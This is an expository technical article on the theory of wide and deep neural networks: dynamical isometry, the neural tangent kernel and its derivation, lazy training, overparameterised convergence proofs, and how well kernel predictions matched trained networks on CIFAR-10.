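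For ReLU, $p=\tfrac12$ whatever the variances, so the spread grows with depth with either Gaussian or orthogonal weights. A critical ReLU network with 200 layers and Gaussian weights stretches some perturbations about 33-fold and shrinks many others almost to zero. Hard tanh with orthogonal weights can avoid this growth in spread. As $\sigma_w$ approaches 1 along the edge, $q^*$ shrinks, nearly all neurons stay in the linear part of hard tanh, and $p$ approaches 1. Keeping $1-p$ near $1/L$ is enough to control the spread through $L$ layers. With Gaussian weights, the spread is $L/p$, which is at least $L$, so it grows with depth even in a purely linear network.

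To see whether the spread matters for learning, Pennington and colleagues trained networks with 200 layers of 400 neurons on CIFAR-10, all with $\chi_1=1$. Tanh networks with orthogonal weights and $\sigma_w^2=1.05$ learned faster than ReLU networks by several orders of magnitude, and the ranking was the same for four optimisers. The choice between orthogonal and Gaussian weights mattered more for these tanh networks than the choice of optimiser, but it made little difference for ReLU networks or for tanh networks with $\sigma_w^2=2$, as the theory predicts. In a follow-up with orthogonal tanh networks, the number of steps needed to reach about 25% accuracy, a low threshold, grew only like $\sqrt L$. A small positive $q^*$ gave faster learning and better test accuracy than perfect isometry, which requires $q^*=0$, where the network is effectively linear.

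### A plain network with 10,000 layers

Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, extended these ideas to convolutional networks, which were the standard models for images. A convolutional layer slides a small filter over the image and applies the same weights at every position. Its width is the number of separate feature maps, called channels, that it computes. At the time, networks with hundreds of layers depended on residual connections, which let the signal skip past a layer unchanged, or on batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values across a batch of examples. Xiao and colleagues asked whether a plain network could train at such depths without either.

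Convolutional networks with many channels have the same edge of chaos as fully connected networks. On MNIST, the trainable depth was again about $6\xi_c$. Orthogonal weights again made a large difference on the edge. A 4,000-layer network with Gaussian weights was still below 60% accuracy on MNIST after 90,000 training steps, while one with orthogonal weights of the same variance reached 95% after 10,000.

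Even with isometry, test accuracy fell as depth increased. On CIFAR-10, networks with orthogonal filters reached 100% training accuracy at depths into the thousands, but test accuracy was about 70% at 2,048 layers and barely better than a fully connected network's at 8,192. This happens because a random filter whose weights have equal variance at every position mixes neighbouring pixels, so each layer blurs the covariance between different places in the image. Each spatial pattern in that covariance has its own factor $\lambda\le1$ and its own depth scale, which is $-1/\log(\lambda\chi_1)$ near the edge of chaos. At $\chi_1=1$ the scale is infinite only for patterns with $\lambda=1$, which are spatially uniform. All finer structure fades with depth, so a very deep convolutional network starts training with almost no information about where things are in the image.

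The remedy was to start with filters that do not mix spatial positions. The "Delta-Orthogonal" initialisation puts a random orthogonal matrix at the centre of each filter and zeros everywhere else. Every $\lambda$ is then 1, and training can introduce mixing where it helps. With this initialisation and tanh activations, Xiao and colleagues trained plain networks of 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 layers, and the number of epochs needed did not depend on depth. The 10,000-layer network reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10.

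The deeper networks had to shrink the images in their first layers to limit computation. A 50-layer network that did not do this reached 89.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy stopped improving beyond some tens or hundreds of layers. Xiao and colleagues inferred that residual connections and batch normalisation probably make models better, as well as making deep ones trainable.

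## The 2018 theorem on training infinitely wide networks

Correlation maps and depth scales describe a network before training. During training, the weights are no longer independent, and Jacot and colleagues described this stage by tracking the network's outputs instead of its weights.

### From the chain rule to a kernel

The loss depends on the parameters only through the outputs at the training points. Under gradient flow the parameters therefore move according to

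$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial f_t(x_i)}\,\nabla_\theta f_t(x_i),$$

where $f_t$ is the network's function at time $t$. Applying the chain rule once more gives the motion of the output at any input $x$, whether or not it is in the training set:

$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt}=\nabla_\theta f_t(x)\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat\Theta_t(x,x_i)\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial f_t(x_i)},\qquad \hat\Theta_t(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f_t(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_t(x').$$

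The inner product $\hat\Theta_t$ is the empirical NTK. For the squared loss, the derivative $\partial\mathcal L/\partial f_t(x_i)$ is the current error $f_t(x_i)-y_i$. Each training example therefore changes the output at $x$ in proportion to its error times its kernel value with $x$.

This equation is exact for any differentiable model of any size. But $\hat\Theta_t$ depends on the parameters, so it is random at the start and changes during training, and the equation alone doesn't determine how the outputs evolve. If $\hat\Theta_t$ were fixed, training would be much simpler, because the squared loss is a convex quadratic function of the outputs, even though it is a complicated function of the parameters with many places where gradient descent could get stuck.

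### The kernel at initialisation

The first result of Jacot and colleagues removes the randomness. Fix the depth $L$, use the NTK parameterisation, and let $\phi$ be Lipschitz, which means that its slope never exceeds some constant. As the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity, $\hat\Theta_0(x,x')$ converges in probability to a number that is the same for every random draw. This limiting NTK is $\Theta=\Theta^L$, where $\Theta^1=\Sigma^1$ and

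$$\Theta^{l+1}(x,x')=\Theta^{l}(x,x')\,\dot\Sigma^{l+1}(x,x')+\Sigma^{l+1}(x,x'),\qquad \dot\Sigma^{l+1}(x,x')=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E[\phi'(u)\phi'(v)].$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the same Gaussian pair as in the recursion for $\Sigma^{l+1}$.

To derive the recursion, take a network with $l+1$ layers and separate the last layer's parameters from the rest. The inner product of the last layer's gradients tends to $\Sigma^{l+1}$. The earlier parameters, written together as $\tilde\theta$, affect the output only through the pre-activations $z_i^l$, so

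$$\nabla_{\tilde\theta}f(x)=\frac{\sigma_w}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i\,\phi'\big(z_i^l(x)\big)\,\nabla_{\tilde\theta}z_i^l(x).$$

The inner product of two such sums has $n^2$ terms, and each contains a factor $\nabla z_i^l(x)\cdot\nabla z_k^l(x')$. By induction, this factor tends to $\Theta^l(x,x')$ when $i=k$ and to zero otherwise. Only the $n$ terms with $i=k$ contribute to the limit, and they give $\Theta^l(x,x')$ times an average of $\sigma_w^2\,\omega_i^2\,\phi'(z_i^l(x))\,\phi'(z_i^l(x'))$ over the neurons. This average tends to $\dot\Sigma^{l+1}(x,x')$ by the law of large numbers.

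The summand $\Sigma^{l+1}$ is therefore the contribution of the last layer's learning, and $\Theta^l\dot\Sigma^{l+1}$ is the contribution of all the layers below it. The factor $\dot\Sigma^{l+1}$ measures how much a change made lower down grows or shrinks as it passes through the next layer. Once the lengths of the inputs have settled, it equals the slope $\mathcal C'(c)$ of the correlation map, and for $x=x'$ it is $\chi_1$. Writing out the recursion in full gives one term per layer:

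$$\Theta^L=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Sigma^l\,\dot\Sigma^{l+1}\,\dot\Sigma^{l+2}\cdots\dot\Sigma^{L}.$$

In a network with several outputs, the limiting kernel between two different outputs is zero, so the network trains like several separate networks with one output each.

### Two inputs, three layers

Take a ReLU network with $L=3$ at the edge of chaos, $\sigma_w^2=2$ and $\sigma_b=0$, and two orthogonal inputs whose lengths make every pre-activation variance 1. For ReLU, $\dot\Sigma^{l+1}=(\pi-\arccos c^l)/\pi$, where $c^l$ is the correlation in layer $l$. For a single input this factor is 1, so each of the three layers adds 1 to the diagonal of the kernel. The kernel between the two inputs grows more slowly:

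| Layer $l$ | $\Sigma^l(x,x')$ | $\dot\Sigma^l(x,x')$ | $\Theta^l(x,x')$ | $\Theta^l(x,x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.318 | 0.500 | 0.318 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.494 | 0.603 | 0.318 × 0.603 + 0.494 = 0.686 | 3 |

The kernel matrix on the two inputs is therefore

$$\Theta(X,X)=\begin{pmatrix}3&0.686\\0.686&3\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalue 3.69 for the direction $(1,1)$, in which both outputs move together, and 2.31 for $(1,-1)$, in which they move apart. The ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue is the condition number $\kappa$, here 1.59. The NNGP kernel of the same network has eigenvalues 1.49 and 0.51, so its condition number is 2.95. Relative to the diagonal, the NTK makes the inputs less alike, because the first layer's contribution still treats orthogonal inputs as unrelated.

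### Why the kernel stays constant

The second result of Jacot and colleagues concerns training. It also requires the activation function to be twice differentiable with a bounded second derivative, and the total size of the training signal $d_t$, integrated from time 0 to $T$, to stay bounded as the widths grow. For gradient flow, $d_t$ is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. With the squared loss, this is the remaining error, which never grows during training, so the condition holds. Under these assumptions, $\hat\Theta_t$ converges to the same $\Theta$ at every time up to $T$, and the equation for the outputs then has a fixed, known kernel.

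A network with one hidden layer and a single number as input is enough to show why. Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey*, use

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,\phi(w_ix),$$

where all the $a_i$ and $w_i$ start as standard Gaussians. Every gradient carries a factor $1/\sqrt n$, so each parameter has an initial size of order 1 and moves only by order $1/\sqrt n$. Multiplying this movement by the gradient again gives its effect on the output, which is of order $1/n$. But there are $n$ neurons, and gradient descent moves them all in directions that reduce the same errors. Their effects add up instead of cancelling, and the total change in the output is of order 1. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, a typical weight moves by around 1% of its initial size and accounts for about a ten-thousandth of what the network learns.

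The kernel of this network is

$$\hat\Theta_t(x,x')=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\phi(w_ix)\,\phi(w_ix')+a_i^2\,\phi'(w_ix)\,\phi'(w_ix')\,x\,x'\Big].$$

The kernel is a sum of $n$ terms divided by $n$. Each term changes by order $1/\sqrt n$, so their average changes by at most that order, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. The output can still change because its sum is divided by only $\sqrt n$, which lets small coordinated changes add up.

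The proof for deep networks goes by induction on depth. The lower layers form a smaller network, and the signal that trains it is the error carried back through the layers above. Jacot and colleagues combined the sizes of the weights and activations, together with their changes since initialisation, into one quantity $A(t)$. They showed that it grows at a rate of at most $A(t)\,\|d_t\|\,C/\sqrt n$ for some constant $C$, and therefore

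$$A(t)\le A(0)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{C}{\sqrt n}\int_0^t\|d_s\|\,ds\Big).$$

Because the total training signal is bounded, the exponent goes to zero as $n$ grows, so $A(t)$ cannot rise above its starting value and the changes vanish.

In this limit, no hidden neuron changes its response to any input during training, and the covariance $\Sigma^l$ in each layer stays what it was at initialisation. Jacot and colleagues found this "somewhat counterintuitive", because people usually suppose that hidden layers learn good representations of the data. The lower layers still contribute to learning, but only through the combined effect of changes that are individually negligible.

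The proof sends the layer widths to infinity one after another, and the theorem's smoothness condition on the activation function excludes ReLU. Jacot and colleagues expected neither restriction to be essential.

### Training one eigenvector at a time

With a fixed kernel and the squared loss, the errors $r_t=f_t(X)-y$ on the training set satisfy $dr_t/dt=-\Theta(X,X)\,r_t$. Let $v_i$ be the eigenvectors of $\Theta(X,X)$, each of length 1, and $\lambda_i$ their eigenvalues. Then

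$$r_t=\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{-\lambda_it}\,(v_i\cdot r_0)\,v_i.$$

Each component of the error decays exponentially at its own rate and without affecting the others.

Give the two inputs of the example the labels 3 and 0. A random network starts with a random output, but the average over many random draws starts at zero. This average is

$$f_t(X)=1.5\,\big(1-e^{-3.69t}\big)\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}+1.5\,\big(1-e^{-2.31t}\big)\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

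The output at the second input starts at 0, its correct label, rises to about 0.25, and then returns to 0. The shared component trains faster, so the large label at the first input raises both outputs early in training. By $t=1$ the outputs are 2.81 and 0.11.

For any other input $x$, integrating the equation for $f_t(x)$ gives

$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\Theta(X,X)t}\big)\big(y-f_0(X)\big).$$

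As $t\to\infty$, the average over random draws becomes $\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}y$, which is kernel regression with the NTK. The matrix $\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}$, with one row for each test input, is the mean predictor. Halverson's *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents this late-time average as the natural answer to what a neural network predicts, since no single random draw is special.

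Individual networks scatter around the average by $f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}f_0(X)$. This is what remains of the random starting function after the network has corrected it at the training points, where it is zero. It is Gaussian, with variance

$$\Sigma(x,x)-2\,\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Sigma(X,x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Sigma(X,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x).$$

Both kernels appear because $\Sigma$ describes the starting function and $\Theta$ describes the training. Lee and colleagues found that these predictions do not match any Bayesian posterior, but noted a possible exception for networks with no activation function and no biases, where the two kernels are proportional.

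A third input of the same length, halfway between the two in angle, has an NTK value of 1.79 with each of them, so networks with all three layers trained predict 1.45 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.41. Training only the last layer replaces $\Theta$ with $\Sigma$ and gives an average of 1.59, with a standard deviation of 0.40. In this example, the choice of which layers to train changes the average prediction by 0.14, which is less than the standard deviation due to random initialization.

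The formula also gives a reason for early stopping, the practice of ending training before the error reaches zero. By time $t$, a network has fitted the components with $\lambda_i$ well above $1/t$ and barely fitted those well below it. If the true pattern in the labels lies mostly along the large eigenvalues and the noise is spread over all of them, stopping early keeps most of the pattern and leaves out much of the noise. Jacot and colleagues offered this argument as a motivation but did not prove it. They supported it with the example of another common kernel, the Gaussian kernel, whose small eigenvalues belong to rapidly oscillating functions.

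The eigenvalues can differ greatly in size. On 512 digits from MNIST, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, for a loss averaged over the examples. At their learning rate of 1.0, the error along the top eigenvector, which is nearly constant across the images, falls by a factor of $e$ in about 22 steps. The same reduction along the second eigenvector takes over 900 steps.

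### When the training error reaches zero

Every component of the error decays to zero exactly when all the eigenvalues of $\Theta(X,X)$ are positive. A kernel is called positive-definite if its matrix has only positive eigenvalues for any set of distinct inputs. Jacot and colleagues proved that the limiting NTK is positive-definite for inputs on the unit sphere if the network has at least one hidden layer and $\phi$ is Lipschitz and not a polynomial.

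The proof of positive-definiteness uses the recursion for $\Theta$. The product $\Theta^l\dot\Sigma^{l+1}$ never has negative eigenvalues, so $\Theta^{l+1}$ is positive-definite whenever $\Sigma^{l+1}$ is. If $\Sigma^l$ is positive-definite, then so is $\Sigma^{l+1}$, so it is enough to check $\Sigma^2$. On the sphere, $\Sigma^2$ is a power series in $x\cdot x'$, and it is positive-definite in every dimension if infinitely many even and infinitely many odd powers have positive coefficients. This holds when $\phi$ is not a polynomial and the network has biases. If $\phi$ is a polynomial, the series has finitely many terms, and for a network with one hidden layer positive-definiteness then fails in some input dimensions.

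The restriction to the sphere matters for networks without biases. Multiplying the input of a ReLU network without biases by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. So if one training input is twice another, the network cannot fit unrelated labels to them, and the kernel matrix has a zero eigenvalue.

A positive smallest eigenvalue is useful even if the kernel moves a little. Suppose that $\hat\Theta_t(X,X)$ never has an eigenvalue below $\lambda_{\min}/2$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue in the limit. Then

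$$\frac{d}{dt}\|r_t\|^2=-2\,r_t^{\top}\hat\Theta_t(X,X)\,r_t\le-\lambda_{\min}\|r_t\|^2,$$

so the squared error shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_{\min}t}$. The kernel does not have to be constant for training to succeed, only to stay away from degeneracy.

### The first numerical checks

Jacot and colleagues tested the theory on ReLU networks, to which their constancy theorem does not strictly apply. They computed the kernel of four-layer networks for inputs on the unit circle, using widths of 500 and 10,000 with ten random initializations each. The average kernel was almost the same at both widths, but it varied much less between initializations at 10,000. After 200 training steps, the kernel of the narrower networks had visibly grown, while that of the wider ones had hardly changed.

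The 2018 paper also compares the functions learned by networks trained for 1,000 steps on four points of the circle with the Gaussian distribution the theory predicts. Both the mean and the spread were close to the prediction, even at width 50. But four points are an easy case, because these networks have thousands of parameters for each label.

The third test used the 512 MNIST digits. The target was the network's own starting function plus a multiple of the second eigenvector. In theory, the function should move to this target in a straight line at an exponential rate. Among networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the wider ones followed the line more closely. The narrower ones converged faster, probably because their kernels grew during training, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate. The experiment confirms the mechanism, but it did not use the digit labels, so it does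 not show how well the kernel classifies digits.

### The network as a linear model

Lee and colleagues restated the result in terms of the parameters. Replace the network by its first-order Taylor expansion around the starting point,

$$f^{\text{lin}}_t(x)=f_0(x)+\nabla_\theta f_0(x)\cdot(\theta_t-\theta_0).$$

This model is linear in the parameters, though not in the input $x$. Its gradients with respect to the parameters are constant, so its kernel stays at $\hat\Theta_0$ and the formulas of the previous sections describe its training exactly. In effect, it is a linear regression whose features are the gradients of the randomly initialized network.

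They proved that a wide network stays close to this model throughout training. Let all hidden layers have width $n$, let $\Theta(X,X)$ have a positive smallest eigenvalue, and train on the squared loss with a learning rate below

$$\eta_{\text{critical}}=\frac{2}{\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max}}.$$

Then, with probability as close to 1 as desired, the largest gap between $f_t(x)$ and $f^{\text{lin}}_t(x)$ over all training time is of order $1/\sqrt n$, for any $x$ of length at most 1. The same bound holds for the change in the kernel. Unlike the result of Jacot and colleagues, the theorem covers gradient descent with finite steps and has no time limit $T$.

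In the linear model, each step multiplies the error along $v_i$ by $1-\eta\lambda_i$, so errors grow if $\eta$ exceeds $2/\lambda_{\max}$. The learning-rate limit $\eta_{\text{critical}}$ is somewhat lower. At that rate, the components with the largest and smallest eigenvalues shrink equally fast, to $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$ of their size at each step. In the two-input example, $\eta_{\text{critical}}$ is $1/3$ and this factor is 0.23. With a condition number $\kappa$ of 1,000, the factor would be 0.998, and halving the slowest errors would take hundreds of steps.

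The theorem also bounds how far the whole parameter vector moves during training. In the NTK parameterisation, this distance does not grow with the width $n$, while the vector's initial length is proportional to $n$. Lee and colleagues checked this by training ReLU networks with three hidden layers for about 131,000 steps on 128 MNIST images. The relative change fell like $1/\sqrt n$ for the input and output weights and like $1/n$ for the much larger matrices between hidden layers. The kernel's change during training was also closer to $1/n$ than to the proved bound of $1/\sqrt n$.

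By contrast, the gap between a particular network's kernel at initialisation, $\hat\Theta_0$, and the infinite-width kernel, $\Theta$, shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$. Computing $\hat\Theta_0$ therefore gives a better forecast of how that network will train than using $\Theta$, and the experiments confirmed this.

Three other experiments compared the theory with trained networks more directly:

- They trained 100 tanh networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons on 128 examples. The mean and variance of the outputs followed the Gaussian formulas throughout training and ended noticeably away from the Bayesian prediction.
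- A ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons learned to separate horses from planes in 256 CIFAR-10 images. The linear model tracked its loss and also individual outputs and weights.
- A wide residual network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with momentum and small batches, stayed close to its linear model, although the theorem covers neither the architecture nor the training method.

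The networks in these experiments were very wide, and the learning rates were small enough for gradient descent to resemble gradient flow. The error between the network and the linear model grew with the size of the dataset and fell with the width. The two also agreed less well under the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification, because some outputs keep growing instead of settling at a target, so small differences can become large late in training.

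Lee and colleagues concluded that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks" might be operating in this regime, but that some layers of modern networks might be far from it. Any model, not just a wide network, can stay close to a linear approximation during training if its output is scaled suitably. This is known as lazy training.

### Convergence proofs at finite width

Whether Jacot and colleagues had proved that training reaches zero error was a matter of interpretation. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, credited them with proving global convergence for infinite width, but Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, disagreed. The disagreement comes from the order of the limits. The constancy theorem fixes a training time $T$ and then sends the width to infinity,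 so the width needed may grow with $T$. But the error reaches zero only as $T$ goes to infinity, so the theorem does not guarantee that any one finite network reaches zero error.

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, closed this gap for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In the main version of their proof, the output weights are fixed at $\pm1$ and only the first layer learns. For inputs of length 1, the kernel is then

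$$\hat\Theta_t(x_i,x_j)=x_i\cdot x_j\times(\text{fraction of neurons active on both inputs}).$$

It changes only when neurons switch on or off. Let $\lambda_0$ be the smallest eigenvalue of its infinite-width limit, which is positive as long as no two inputs are parallel. The argument is a loop:

1. While the smallest eigenvalue stays above $\lambda_0/2$, the length of the error vector shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_0t/2}$.
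2. Each neuron's weight vector moves at a speed of at most $\sqrt{N/n}$ times that length. Since the error shrinks exponentially, the total distance is finite, and it is of order $N/(\lambda_0\sqrt n)$.
3. A neuron can switch on an input only if its pre-activation there started closer to zero than this distance. If the distance is below about $\lambda_0/N^2$, so few neurons switch that the smallest eigenvalue stays above $\lambda_0/2$, as step 1 requires.

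Combining the two distances gives the required width, $n\gtrsim N^6/\lambda_0^4$ for a fixed probability of success. The diagonal of this kernel is $1/2$, so $\lambda_0$ is at most $1/2$. If the unspecified constant in the bound is taken to be 1, the proof requires more than $10^{19}$ neurons for 1,000 training examples.

Three papers extended such results to deep networks within weeks of each other in late 2018. Du, Lee and colleagues treated smooth activation functions and found that the required width grows exponentially with depth in a plain network. In their analysis, a deviation of the first layer's kernel from its limit can grow by a constant factor at every layer. In a residual network of depth $L$ whose blocks they scaled by $1/L$, the factor per layer is $1+O(1/L)$. The product of these factors over $L$ layers is bounded by a constant, so the required width is polynomial in the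 depth. They presented this as a theoretical advantage of residual connections.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues objected that the exponential growth is not inherent to plain networks. They proved a polynomial bound for plain ReLU networks that start at the edge of chaos, with weight variance $2/n$, where signals and gradients stay stable. Du, Lee and colleagues had already noted that a careful initialisation might avoid the exponential growth, so the two results are compatible. They had shown an advantage for residual networks by comparing two upper bounds, and their bound for plain networks was not the best possible.

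*Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2018) covered binary classification. Allen-Zhu and colleagues had assumed a minimum distance between any two training inputs, and this distance tends to shrink as a dataset grows. Zou and colleagues needed a minimum distance only between inputs with different labels. For some losses, including cross-entropy, the network width they require also increases with the accuracy that training must reach.

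| Proof | Network | Required width, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, one hidden layer | ReLU | $N^6/\lambda_0^4$ |
| Du and colleagues, deep | Smooth activation, plain | $N^4\,2^{O(L)}$, times factors that depend on the data |
| Du and colleagues, deep | Smooth activation, residual | $N^4L^2$, times factors that depend on the data |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | ReLU, plain or residual | Polynomial in $N$, $L$ and 1/(distance between inputs) |
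| Zou and colleagues | ReLU, plain, two classes | Polynomial in $N$, $L$ and 1/(distance between classes) |

Du, Lee and colleagues estimated the polynomial of Allen-Zhu and colleagues at about $N^{30}L^{30}$. Allen-Zhu and colleagues agreed that it was too large to apply directly to practical networks, and attributed most of its size to a worst-case treatment of the kink in ReLU. The proofs show that gradient descent can fit any labels, even random ones, if the network is wide enough, but they do not explain why networks of ordinary width can do so. They also give no guarantee about test error beyond what the kernel achieves.

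### Other architectures

The recursion for $\Theta$ applies to fully connected networks. Greg Yang's Tensor Programs made it unnecessary to derive a new recursion and proof for every other architecture. As Golikov and colleagues summarise the method, a tensor program is a list of instructions that starts from random Gaussian matrices and vectors. Each instruction multiplies a vector by one of the matrices or its transpose, adds vectors, or applies a function to each coordinate. Recurrent networks, residual networks and transformers can all be written in this form, and so can backpropagation through them.

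Yang's main theorem concerns averages over the $n$ coordinates of such vectors. Let $g^1,\dots,g^M$ be the vectors that the matrix multiplications and additions produce, and let $\psi$ be any function that grows no faster than a polynomial. Then, as $n\to\infty$,

$$\frac1n\sum_{\alpha=1}^{n}\psi\big(g^1_\alpha,\dots,g^M_\alpha\big)\;\to\;\mathbb E\,\psi(Z^1,\dots,Z^M),$$

where the $Z$ are jointly Gaussian and their means and covariances follow from the instructions by fixed rules. The empirical NTK of a network is an average of this kind, as the example with one hidden layer shows. It therefore has a deterministic limit at initialisation in every architecture that a tensor program can express, and the rules give a recipe for computing it.

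Training fits the same scheme because a gradient step reuses the original random matrices and adds terms built from vectors already in the program, so any fixed number of steps can be written as a longer program. Yang proved in 2020 that the kernel converges at initialisation, and in 2021 Yang and Etai Littwin proved that it keeps its initial value during training. All widths grow together in these proofs, so they do not need the layer-by-layer limit used in the 2018 proof.

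## How well the fixed kernel predicted real networks, 2019–2026

The infinite-width theory predicts a real network's training curve (how fast the error falls), its final test accuracy, and the function it learns (its output on each input). These predictions can succeed or fail separately. A kernel that gives the right function also gives the right accuracy, but a kernel can give the right accuracy and the wrong function, because two classifiers can each be 80% accurate and still disagree on 40% of the images.

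Small experiments supported all three predictions. *Neural Tangents* (2019), which introduced a software library for computing infinite-width kernels, compared an ensemble of 100 networks of width 2,048 with the theory on a toy task. The ensemble's training curve and final predictions both matched the theory.

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, proved that the function also matches at finite width. Their result applies to a ReLU network whose width exceeds some polynomial in $L$, $N$ and $1/\lambda_{\min}$, and whose output is multiplied by a small constant. With high probability, the fully trained network's output at a given test point is within a chosen tolerance of kernel regression with $\Theta$. The small constant makes the random starting function negligible, so a single network ends up near the average prediction. The required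 widths are again far larger than those used in practice. The proof needs a width of order $L^6/\epsilon^4$ just to bring the kernel at initialisation within $(L+1)\epsilon$ of its limit, where $L$ here counts only hidden layers. For five hidden layers and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is more than 100 million neurons per layer if the unspecified constant is 1.

### The exact convolutional kernel

A convolutional network has to turn its last feature maps into a single list of numbers before the output layer. Flattening keeps the value at every position as a separate number. Global average pooling averages each channel over the whole image, so shifting the image barely changes the output.

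Pooling also makes the kernel slow to compute, because the product of two averages involves every pair of positions and the recursion has to track a covariance for each pair. A CIFAR-10 image has $32\times32=1{,}024$ positions, so each layer needs about a million covariances for every pair of images. Researchers had considered the exact computation infeasible for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 and had estimated the kernel from random networks instead. Arora and colleagues wrote an exact algorithm for graphics processors (GPUs) and ran it on the full training set of 50,000 images.

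The networks compared with the kernels had 1,024 channels and $3\times3$ filters, and were trained on the squared loss with the best of three learning rates. To keep the comparison fair, they used no batch normalisation, dropout, weight decay or data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images).

| Depth $L$ | Flattened: network | Flattened: NTK | Pooled: network | Pooled: NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
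| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

With pooling, the networks were 5 to 7 points more accurate than their kernels from depth 4 onwards. With flattening, the kernel was more accurate up to depth 6 but 11 points less accurate at depth 21. The three-layer flattened network did not fully fit its training data even after 3,000 epochs, so its 60.0% accuracy is not a clean comparison. Between depths 4 and 21, the flattened network's accuracy rose by 15 points while its kernel's fell slightly. The kernel's accuracy was therefore within a few points of the network's in some cases, but it did not predict how the network's accuracy depends on depth. The network and kernel must also have computed different functions, since a 5-point gap in accuracy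 means they gave different answers on at least 5% of the test images.

The best kernel reached 77.4% accuracy, 10 points higher than any earlier kernel defined without the training data. Arora and colleagues took the remaining gap as evidence that finite width has benefits, and that theory confined to the kernel regime cannot fully explain why neural networks succeed. They also found that, in separating planes from cars, kernels computed from random networks of 128 channels could be about 5 points less accurate than the exact kernel.

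### Why the verdict depended on training choices

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, varied the training choices to find out where such gaps come from. They trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, tuned on 5,000 and tested on 10,000. Their fully connected ReLU networks had three layers of width 2,048, and their convolutional ones had eight layers of 512 channels. To stay close to the theory, they trained the baseline with the squared loss, no regularisation and a learning rate no higher than $\eta_{\text{critical}}$. The table gives their results in the NTK parameterisation.

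| CIFAR-10 test accuracy (2020) | Fully connected | Convolutional, flattened | Convolutional, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-width NTK | 58.3% | 66.8% | 77.0% |
| Infinite-width NNGP kernel | 58.6% | 66.7% | 78.0% |
| Baseline network | 46.2% | 60.7% | 80.6% |
| Ensemble of 64 baseline networks | 58.1% | 71.3% | 85.2% |
| One network, with weight decay, tuned learning rate and early stopping | 55.4% | 77.5% | 82.4% |

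For fully connected networks, the 12-point gap between the baseline and the NTK came mainly from variation between random initializations. Averaging the outputs of 64 networks removed most of this variation and brought the accuracy to within 0.2 points of the kernel's. Subtracting a single network's initial function from its output also raised its accuracy, to 51.7%. For networks with pooling, averaging widened the gap with the kernel. The ensemble was 8 points more accurate than the kernel, so the kernel did not correctly predict the average function.

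Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, breaks the correspondence because it pulls the weights towards zero. The usual regularisation of kernel regression, which adds a constant to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, corresponds to pulling them towards their starting values instead. Flattened networks scored 10 to 15 points higher with weight decay and early stopping than with weight decay alone, and outperformed the kernels.

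At learning rates too high for the linear model, a real network can move to a region of lower curvature where training is stable again. Large learning rates added one or two points for fully connected and pooled networks. For flattened networks, they added about five points in the standard parameterisation and almost nothing in the NTK parameterisation.

Weight decay also helped by up to 6 points more in the NTK parameterisation than in the standard one. Since $W=\omega/\sqrt n$ up to a constant, a penalty on $\sum\omega^2$ is a penalty on $n\sum W^2$, which penalises wide layers more strongly. When Lee and colleagues added the factor $n$ to the penalty in the standard parameterisation, weight decay became more helpful there too.

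Whitening is a preprocessing step that rescales the inputs so that their variance is more even across directions in pixel space. Tuned whitening raised the pooled NTK's accuracy from 77.0% to 83.2%, compared with 83.8% for the baseline network with the same inputs.

When Lee and colleagues tuned the regularisation of each kernel, the NNGP kernel usually matched or beat the NTK, even though the NNGP kernel describes networks in which only the last layer learns. Good accuracy from the NTK is therefore weak evidence that it captures what the lower layers learn.

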